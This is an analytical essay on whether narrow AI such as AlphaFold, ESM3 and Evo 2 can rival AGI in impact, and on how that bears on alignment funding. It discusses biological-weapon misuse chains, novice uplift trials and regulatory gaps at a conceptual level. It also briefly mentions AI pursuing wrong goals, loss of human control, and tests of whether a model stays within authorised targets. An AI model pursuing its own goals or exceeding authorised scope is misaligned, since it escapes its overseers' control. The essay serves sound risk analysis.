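# Whether narrow AI can matter as much as AGI, and what follows for AGI alignment work

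## The argument and its terms

Researchers commonly sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by the range of tasks they can do. Developers build or train a narrow system for a single task or class of tasks, such as predicting the structure of a protein. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though experts disagree about where the line falls. Much research on AI risk is about how to align future AGI. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This research is motivated by the fear that people could lose control of a system that is as capable as they are but pursues something else.

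Some people think this emphasis is a mistake. On their view, AI built for one high-impact task could change the world as much as AGI would, and could do it earlier, so the money and researchers now devoted to aligning AGI would do more good elsewhere. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some narrow systems can have an impact on the scale of AGI's.
2. Those systems arrive sooner than AGI.
3. Work on aligning AGI does little about the risks they bring.
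4. The people and money available for reducing AI risk are limited.

So effort should move away from AGI alignment.

All four premises are factual claims, and hardly anyone disputes the fourth. The conclusion is about priorities, and it does not yet follow from the premises. It follows only if one more researcher would prevent more harm by working on narrow systems than by working on AGI alignment. Premise 1 bears on the value of working on narrow systems, since a larger possible harm leaves more to prevent. Premise 3 removes one benefit of alignment research, which is whatever it would do for narrow systems on the side. The remaining benefit depends on how likely an AGI catastrophe is and how far alignment work lowers that likelihood, and the premises don't cover either. A funder could therefore accept every premise and consistently continue funding AGI alignment.

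The argument also conflates impact with risk. A system that predicts protein structures may change medicine enormously, and almost entirely for the better. It would then satisfy premise 1 without giving anyone a reason to move safety funding towards it.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* is a recent statement of the first two premises. It argues that a malicious expert who wants a novel bioweapon needs only a model that is strong in biology. It makes the same point about large-scale cyberattacks and about helping non-experts build a dirty bomb. Its argument about timing is that AI progress has been uneven so far, with models beating people in some areas and lagging well behind them in others. If that continues, the first society-wide dangers should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest. But the article does not go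 on to the conclusion. It grants that loss of control depends on AGI, and it advises readers to keep worrying about AGI while also watching for dangers from narrower systems.

### Three properties and three kinds of harm

"Narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task a system can handle, but people often use the words as if they also described how well the system performs or whether it acts on its own. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), uses two examples to distinguish generality from level of capability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, were general even though they could barely put a paragraph together.

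Agency, meaning the pursuit of a goal over many steps, also varies independently. A missile that searches for a target, chooses one and steers towards it has a fair amount of agency in a very narrow domain. A chatbot that answers one question and stops may cover thousands of subjects but have almost no agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise lists capability, autonomy and access to the outside world as distinct conditions, and points out that people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy.

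Part of the disagreement is between people who can both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of harm. Those who call narrow AI dangerous usually have in mind a system that is very capable in one field, with a person supplying the intentions, while those who think only AGI is dangerous usually have in mind a system with broad abilities and its own goals.

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted. Alignment researchers study one kind of accident, misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong goal. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a system that works as instructed. Structural harm is harm that nobody intends and that occurs without any malfunction. For example, two armies might each hand decisions to faster machines because each expects the other to do so, which makes an unintended war more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki use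 slightly different categories: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They note that these need not share causes or safeguards.

That observation is the best support for premise 3. Alignment work tries to prevent misalignment, and a perfectly obedient model would give a terrorist exactly what he asked for. Yet the definition of alignment mentions both developers and users, who may want opposite things. Training a model to refuse requests for pathogen designs aligns it with the developer against the user. Much of premise 3 depends on whether such work counts as "AGI alignment", which is more a matter of how one defines the field than of any experiment.

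### How large an impact

Premise 1 compares sizes of impact, so it needs a scale. The term "AGI" doesn't provide one because it describes abilities. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Transformative AI* contrasts it with "transformative AI", which describes effects.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was about to make AI risk a priority. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy stressed in a separate note how extreme a change it meant, compared with looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

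- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

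Surveillance and weapons are the obvious ways narrow systems could qualify as transformative. Karnofsky meant to include narrow systems. He described systems that speed up a few highly important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere, and a leap in surveillance once machines can interpret large amounts of data cheaply. He said that whether the surveillance example would qualify depended on how things played out.

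Under this definition, anything that qualifies as AGI would probably also qualify as transformative AI, but the reverse does not hold. Transformative AI should therefore arrive no later than AGI, because there are more ways to reach it. Karnofsky relied on this when he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that the large number of possible paths mattered to his estimate. This argument supports premise 2 less than it appears to. Even with many possible paths, the first transformative system could turn out to be an AGI, and a definition that allows for a narrow route is not evidence that one exists.

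In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) thought writers were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three levels of change and three tests to tell them apart.

Every level requires practically irreversible change. A change passes this test if no group could undo it, even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity passes because hospitals and trade now depend on it, and removing it would probably kill people on a catastrophic scale. Nuclear weapons pass because they permanently changed what a great power must consider before fighting another. The second test is breadth, or how many aspects of life and society the change reaches. The third is extremity, or the size of the change relative to its period. A change is extreme enough for the top level if it visibly changes the trend in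 long-run measures of human progress and well-being, as industrialisation did.

| Level | Irreversible? | Broad? | Extreme? | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Yes, mainly within one domain | No | Not required | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative AI | Yes | Yes, most important aspects of life | Not required | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
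| Radically transformative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to the bottom row of the table, so two well-known texts use the same word for different sizes of change. In the loosest sense, transformative AI is any AI, however narrow or general, that has very large and practically irreversible effects on society.

Defenders of premise 1 like the nuclear example because a bomb does one thing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it to illustrate the lowest level. In their account, nuclear technology affected a few domains, chiefly the military and infrastructure, and the bomb, unlike plant domestication or steam power, did not lead, at least directly, to technologies that transformed society more broadly. The example therefore shows that a single-purpose technology can permanently change one domain. People who expect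 AGI to matter usually expect something closer to the industrial revolution. To argue that a narrow system could matter that much, one has to add that the change in its domain spreads to the rest of life.

Narrow AI might matter as much as AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention that AI surveillance could lead to robust authoritarianism, and autonomous weapons to an unprecedented war between great powers. Their framework handles such cases awkwardly. For practical reasons, they let breadth and extremity rise together, which leaves no row for a technology with one use and a small chance of ruinous effects everywhere. Nuclear weapons arguably belong in that missing row too, since a full exchange would do far more damage than they have done since 1945.

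Most of the candidates Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose for the two higher levels are not narrow systems. For the middle level, they name language models and offline reinforcement learning (learning to make decisions from recorded data), both of which can spread across many sectors. For the top level, they imagine AI that performs most economically relevant work, either as one human-level system or as a collection of separate services of the kind the researcher Eric Drexler described. They find no agreed historical case of a single technology producing change on that scale alone; such change came from clusters of technologies. So if narrow AI ever matches AGI in breadth and extremity, it will more plausibly be through many systems together than through one.

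### Whether existential risk needs breadth

Much of the case for AGI alignment rests on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) suggests a premise that conflicts with premise 1. He writes that an AI system might need the deep understanding across domains that lets people carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies before it could be a major source of existential risk. For example, an AI trying to invent and deploy advanced nanotechnology would have to read scientific papers, plan and run experiments, interpret the results, and predict what other actors would do. His judgment that the systems of 2022 fell short is now dated, but his claim about what an AI might need does not depend on it.

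The example assumes the AI does every step itself. When someone misuses an AI, the person does the reading, planning and predicting, and the AI supplies the one ability the person lacks. McAleese's premise is therefore quite strong when applied to an autonomous narrow system taking over the world, but much weaker when applied to a narrow system used by a capable group. How much weaker depends on how hard the remaining steps are for people, which varies by field.

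Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for claims of this kind. They separate three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good any real influence over their future. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain more than how a disaster would begin. Human populations live far apart in very different circumstances, so the argument must also show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Their analysis is conceptual and offers no probabilities, but by its standard many arguments about narrow AI are incomplete, because they describe a terrible event without explaining why nobody would recover from it. Permanent disempowerment, by contrast, could come about gradually through delegation and dependence, without any acute disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki also think human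 control could become inadequate without AI surpassing people in every cognitive domain, since a more limited system can be hard to control if it is connected to enough consequential decisions.

Risk factors fall between "existential" and "merely terrible" harms. They make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. A narrow system that raised the chance of a great-power war, or weakened a society's ability to agree on facts, would be a risk factor even if it could never kill everyone. So McAleese could be right about direct causes of extinction, and narrow systems could still deserve a share of the effort. The size of that share would depend on how much each system raised the risk of existential catastrophe, which is harder to estimate than a death toll.

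### Before AGI, or after it

Premise 2 also has a problem, because "sooner than AGI" depends on AGI having an arrival date, and by late 2026 informed people disagreed about whether that date had passed.

The dispute sharpened on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as having saturated ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle environments that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day by ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that passes information between model and puzzle). It reports 99.9% with a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long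 conversations. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, and ARC Prize uses it to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

Even given the higher figure, ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra a step change and found that, with the more generous harness, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

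OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) observes that OpenAI itself made no official declaration. Some researchers think AGI arrived years earlier. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks it began when machines acquired language. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since well before the term became popular, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn.

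Newer models have not settled whether AGI has arrived. In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against a modest definition: as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. His answer was "almost". The model designed and wrote up an original study of company registrations that he ranked above what he expects of second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis after every criticism and never cut anything. On 22 November Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, a long-standing critic of such claims, replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, a skill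 that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. The same month Zvi, in his weekly newsletter *AI #195*, still treated it as uncertain whether AI able to do all remote work would arrive within a year.

Whether premise 2 is true therefore depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI came with the first language models, almost every system that now worries people arrived after it, and the premise is false. By LeCun's standard, AGI is still to come, and a dangerous narrow system would come before it. A more useful premise would leave AGI out and compare particular abilities, such as whether AI that lets a novice make a pathogen comes before AI that can escape human control. Transformer similarly borrows policy researcher Helen Toner's idea of estimating "timelines till things get crazy" instead.

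Comparing abilities also accounts for the general-purpose models that now lead the field, which the contrast between narrow AI and AGI leaves out. These models handle many kinds of task, whether or not they count as AGI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with stronger and weaker safeguards against misuse. The model writes software and does office work. Anthropic says that it also accurately modelled 28 of the 34 protein shells for gene therapy that it attempted, and that on a simulated two-armed robot it outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

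A cyberattack using such a model would do its harm in one domain, as an attack using a narrow system would, but the model itself would have a far wider range of abilities. Transformer's examples include the emotional pull of GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot, so part of its case for the danger of narrow AI rests on systems that are not narrow. Premise 3 also becomes harder to apply. OpenAI tested Astra both for its skill at exploiting software flaws, which a criminal could misuse, and for whether it stays within its authorised targets, which is a question of alignment. Neither test requires agreement on whether Astra is AGI.

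## Biological models and the steps they leave to people

AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of a narrow system with large benefits. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, or structure. This structure largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids (the protein's sequence) cheaply from DNA, but Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that finding a single structure by experiment takes months or years and perhaps $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, experiments had produced about 130,000 distinct structures, while databases held hundreds of millions of sequences.

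AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, but DeepMind trained it on protein sequences and known structures instead of ordinary text (Fortune, 2025). DeepMind also included data on which sequences seem to evolve together, which gives clues to a protein's shape. AlphaFold2 came close to experimental accuracy in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Andrei Lupas, one of the scientists who assessed it, said it would change medicine, research and bioengineering, and added, "It will change everything." DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions in July 2021, and the free database now holds over 200 million.

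Scientists took up AlphaFold2 quickly. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found nearly 41,000 papers that directly cite its core publications, and estimated that 218,000 articles used some element of it in their methods. Google DeepMind (2025) gives similar figures. These counts come from chains of citations, so they probably overstate how much people rely on the tool day to day.

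### What AlphaFold changed

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold2 with others in structural biology, the field that studies protein shapes. The adopters submitted 45% to 49% more experimentally determined structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural-biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but this advantage disappeared when the study compared researchers or laboratories instead of papers. The study can't fully separate the tool's effect from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't. Innovation Growth Lab, which ran the study, discloses that Google DeepMind supported it, though the lab kept control of the method.

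Hill and Stein looked at the whole field and found that the rate at which scientists determine structures by experiment had barely changed. This result and the 45% figure can both be right. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, link 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold2. If AlphaFold2 increased the number of structures from those papers by 45%, it increased the field's total by only about 7%, which is easy to miss in yearly data. The most productive laboratories may also have adopted the tool first, in which case part of the 45% was not caused by AlphaFold2.

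So far, scientists have mostly used predictions to help with experiments rather than replace them. A crystallographer has to turn X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional model, which is easier when starting from a similar structure, and a predicted structure can serve this purpose. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of Hill and Stein's paper, reports that among proteins that had no similar structure already solved, over half of new structures used a template derived from AlphaFold by the end of 2024.

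The clearest change is in what scientists study. Before AlphaFold, only about 8% of the proteins in a well-curated database had an experimental structure. Hill and Stein treat those proteins as a control group, since a prediction added little to what people knew about them. Basic research on the other proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the control group, and by more than 35% by 2024. Sun and colleagues find the same shift in the share of structural work devoted to novel proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, also find that the tool benefits researchers at lower-ranked universities.

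No comparable change has occurred in drug research yet. An early step in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein found no rise in published tests of this kind on the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. The data are noisy and drug companies keep many experiments private, so they could have missed a modest increase. Their explanation is that scientists must learn what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease before they have reason to aim a drug at it.

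On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, AlphaFold may already qualify for the lowest level, a practically irreversible change within one domain. It satisfies premise 2 if AGI did not arrive before 2021. But the evidence so far shows a much smaller change than people expect from AGI, more because of how much work remains after AlphaFold's predictions than because of their quality.

### The bottleneck formula

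Suppose a project takes a total time T, and a share s of that time goes on work that AI can speed up. If AI makes this work k times faster, it now takes sT/k. The rest still takes (1 − s)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from faster hardware. However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − s), because the steps that AI hasn't sped up still take as long as before.

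In a hypothetical ten-year drug project, working out a protein's structure takes one year. If AI makes that step instant, nine years remain, and the project is about 1.11 times faster. A better predictor can't improve on this, because the step already takes no time. Making half the project ten times faster would speed up the whole project more, by a factor of about 1.8, even though each step in that half would still take some time.

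Hill and Stein cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones that is based on the same quantities: the share of research tasks AI can perform, how much better it performs them, and the bottlenecks that remain. Economists also apply this reasoning to whole economies.

In the formula, AGI's advantage is a larger s. A narrow system speeds up one kind of step, while a general one could also read the literature, choose the target, plan the experiments and write up the results. But AGI has bottlenecks too. Suppose that six of the ten years are spent waiting for cells to grow and for patients to respond to treatment. An AGI that did everything else instantly would still need six years, a speed-up of about 1.7. The narrow system's speed-up was 1.11, so the two differ less in speed-up than in ability. The 1.7 would rise if AGI found a way to shorten the trials themselves, and people who expect AGI to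 transform research usually expect it to do so.

The formula also counts only gains in speed, so it can understate the value of narrow systems that change what a project works on. AlphaFold has led scientists to choose different proteins, and a better choice early on could make success more likely later. If better targets raised the share of drug candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many new drugs, even if every trial took as long as before. Nobody has yet shown that AlphaFold has this effect. Innovation Growth Lab attributes part of AlphaFold's success to how well it fits into existing laboratory methods, and describes integration as the bottleneck for AI in science generally.

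### Models that design proteins and genomes

AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein that someone already has in mind. More recent models propose new proteins, and some propose whole genomes.

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 works with a protein's sequence, structure and function. The user supplies part of this information, and the model fills in the rest, much as a language model fills in a missing word. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes ESM3's best-known result, the design of a working green fluorescent protein, a kind of protein biologists use as a glowing label. Its sequence was only 58% identical to that of its nearest known relative. By one estimate, evolution would need hundreds of millions of years to produce a difference that large.

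Evo 2's developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA letters from all branches of life, and it can generate sequences up to the length of a small genome. In 2025 researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, starting from a well-known phage with a very small genome. Sixteen of the designs produced viable phages in the laboratory that differed substantially from known ones. This was a considerable step beyond designing single proteins, because the parts of a genome have to work together.

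It was also a limited step. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that Evo 2 produces viable phage genomes only when they are closely related to known ones. They treat predicting a structure, designing a protein, building a viable organism and producing a dangerous organism as separate achievements. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. A new sequence need not be harmful, and a virus that could cause a pandemic would need several other traits at once. As of their review, in September 2026, no published study had used AI to design a novel human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed the result by experiment.

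Such models are narrow in the sense that they handle one class of tasks, although ESM3 handles many tasks within protein science. They are no longer the only systems that can do this work. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, has designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that experiments confirmed the designs. Anthropic's claim about gene-therapy shells, mentioned earlier, supports the same conclusion.

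### Misuse as a chain of steps

The same kind of reasoning applies to a biological attack, which also takes many steps. Here the chance of success matters most, because the whole attack fails if any necessary step fails.

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and a group has a 20% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. A narrow system that makes one step certain raises that chance to 0.16%, a fivefold increase. Modest help with every step, enough to raise each from 20% to 40%, raises the overall chance to about 1%, which is 32 times the original figure. Raising every step to just under 28% would achieve as much as making one step certain.

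| Help the group receives | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None: five steps at 20% | 0.032% | 3.1% |
| One step certain, four at 20% | 0.16% | 14.8% |
| All five steps at 40% | 1.02% | 64.3% |

If the steps are equally hard, as these numbers assume, a general assistant that is fairly good at everything is much more dangerous than a specialised tool that is perfect at one thing. If instead design had a 1% chance of success and the other four steps 50% each, perfecting design alone would raise the total a hundredfold. The same tool would hardly help a group whose main difficulty was laboratory work. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to remain limited by their expertise and practical skills, while organised groups can pool what their members know. They also note that state programmes are already highly capable, so AI might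 help them less in relative terms but more in absolute terms. A specialised design tool is therefore most worrying when used by people who can already do everything else, which is roughly the situation of Transformer's malicious expert.

People who worry about narrow systems have a good reply to arguments from small percentages. A drug company needs a reasonable rate of success across its projects, but one successful attack might be enough for a catastrophe. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Help with a single step raises that chance from 3% to about 15%, an increase no sensible government would ignore. Easier steps might also tempt more people to try, which the table doesn't include. The bottleneck argument is therefore fairly reassuring about how fast AI will change medicine, but much less so about misuse. Showing that such a catastrophe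 would be existential still takes the further argument about recovery that Sienicki and Sienicki ask for.

Real chains are more complicated than five equal steps. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use a seven-step chain, from the intention to attack to release, and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of the steps easier. They argue that a tool can add to real-world risk without shifting the whole chain by itself, citing earlier modelling in which easing several steps raised the chance of success. The arithmetic supports this, but their ratings of the individual steps are weaker evidence because they are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation. They also acknowledge that their chain combines acquiring materials, getting access to a laboratory and avoiding detection into one step, although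 these may be the hardest parts.

### How many tools, and how dangerous

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools is the broadest attempt to catalogue specialised systems. RAND, a research institute, produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the index identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The analysts assessed 57 leading tools in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. They found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier ones.

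Once someone has downloaded an open model, its developer can't withdraw it or watch how it is used. But the index rates what tools can do, and it would take several more steps to show that they help anyone do harm. In the RAND Europe presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) stresses that the same design models could speed up vaccines or serve harmful ends, and that they pose a different kind of threat than language models do. RAND is following up the index with an observatory, described in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

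### What happened when novices tried

Trials give more direct evidence of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the most careful one, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a common laboratory virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received no technical instruction, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

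Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). A difference of one person is not evidence of an effect in either direction.

The same is partly true of the trial as a whole. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. So few participants succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The language-model group did better on other measures, leading on four of the five individual tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. The models helped most with growing human cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimate that access to a model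 multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

In the five-step calculation, a gain of 1.42 at every step would multiply the overall chance of success by nearly six. The two ends of the interval give about 0.2 and more than 100, so the trial is consistent with both a lower chance of success and a very large increase. The gains also may not multiply so neatly. For the core sequence, the researchers' model gave a ratio of 1.32, slightly below its figure for one typical task. This could happen if the steps are not independent because a few capable people tend to succeed at everything. It could also be noise, since there were only nine completions in total.

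Both groups of participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. Participants with access to the models lost confidence in them over the eight weeks, while those without access came to think the models would have helped.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people questions and programming problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did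 better alone than with novices, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. The study was small, with one group of 10 participants and another of 47, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. Answering hard questions is only part of making something in a laboratory, so a large gain on that part can make little or no difference to the overall result, as the bottleneck formula predicts. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude from the wider literature that AI helps mostly with digital tasks, while practical skill and physical work remain substantial barriers. They also cite an analysis according to which these barriers are overstated.

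Neither study is strong evidence about the worst case. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate what the most capable systems could do. Their participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder than the trial. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

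### General agents with specialised tools

Both trials tested general-purpose models. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Halstead, 2024) suggested that specialised tools might pose greater risks than chatbots and would probably need their own policy. That may be right, but the best-known uplift trials did not test it. Testing it is difficult partly because novices would hardly know how to query ESM3 or use its output. Specialised tools should help experts most, and it is harder to recruit hundreds of experts who can design a protein than hundreds of students.

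General-purpose agents could remove that obstacle. An agent is a model that plans a task, uses other software to carry it out and acts on the results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief by Chan and colleagues for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, discusses agents that use biological tools and gives several examples. CRISPR-GPT, a system built from language-model agents, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. In another study, a general-purpose OpenAI model wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

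In the five-step calculation, a specialised tool makes success at one step very likely, while an agent slightly raises the chance of success at every step. If an agent doubled each chance to 40% and a design tool made one step certain, the overall chance of success would be about 2.6%, or 80 times the original 0.032%. These numbers are again invented, but they show why it may be a mistake to assess the two kinds of system separately. An agent can supply the skill that a novice lacks in using the tool, and can draw on the tool for depth it lacks itself. Whether specialised tools will remain better than general models at their own tasks is a separate question, which also arises in mathematics and AI research.

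Premise 3, that work on aligning AGI does little about the risks of narrow systems, applies differently to the general-purpose agent and the biological model in this combination. Training the agent to refuse dangerous requests is arguably alignment work, but ESM3 doesn't hold conversations in which it could refuse a request. Chan and colleagues conclude that alignment techniques for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones, which supports premise 3 for the biological models themselves.

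Developers of biological models have instead tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, with some effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 became noticeably worse at virus-related tasks without viral proteins in its training data, and that Evo 2 did poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded the relevant group of genomes. Researchers later restored some of the missing ability through further training on such data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose five levels of control on the data itself, with no restrictions on the vast majority of biological data and the tightest on new data about what makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order are another point of control, because a design can do nothing until someone turns it into a molecule. Screening their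 orders works whatever kind of AI produced the design, though Chan and colleagues warn that screening by similarity to known threats may miss unfamiliar sequences.

### Whether ESM3 is "general-purpose" in law

The EU AI Act shows what can go wrong when rules depend on a model's breadth. Its strictest duties for models apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons. A model must count as general-purpose to fall into this class. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 should be covered, but conclude that it does not currently appear to be.

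The Act itself requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't say whether many tasks within one science would be enough. One of its explanatory recitals suggests that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and were trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision. The openly available version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. An annex listing the criteria for systemic risk also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

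The European Commission's non-binding guidelines are narrower. They treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, which evidently don't count as language under the guidelines. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition.

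Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version of ESM3 passes the computing threshold, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ calculations. That figure is doubtful. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each unit of data. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion units they report, one pass through the data would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ calculations, well under the threshold. Their figure is much closer to the estimate for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If it belongs to that version, the small open version, which anyone can download and which worries them most, might fall outside the guidelines even if the language requirement were dropped.

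They propose several remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a systemic risk by its own decision, even though the model is below the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations at which that label becomes automatic. It could also drop the language requirement from its guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk, or use other laws, such as export controls.

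Qureshi and colleagues say that the same gap may apply to AlphaFold, but reading "generality" broadly enough to catch every versatile protein model could burden useful research without much gain in safety. Amending the Act would take longer but would let regulators ask directly whether a model helps someone cause large-scale harm. The drafters would still have to decide how to treat a tool that looks harmless but becomes dangerous once a general-purpose agent can run it.

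## Weapons, surveillance and nuclear deterrence

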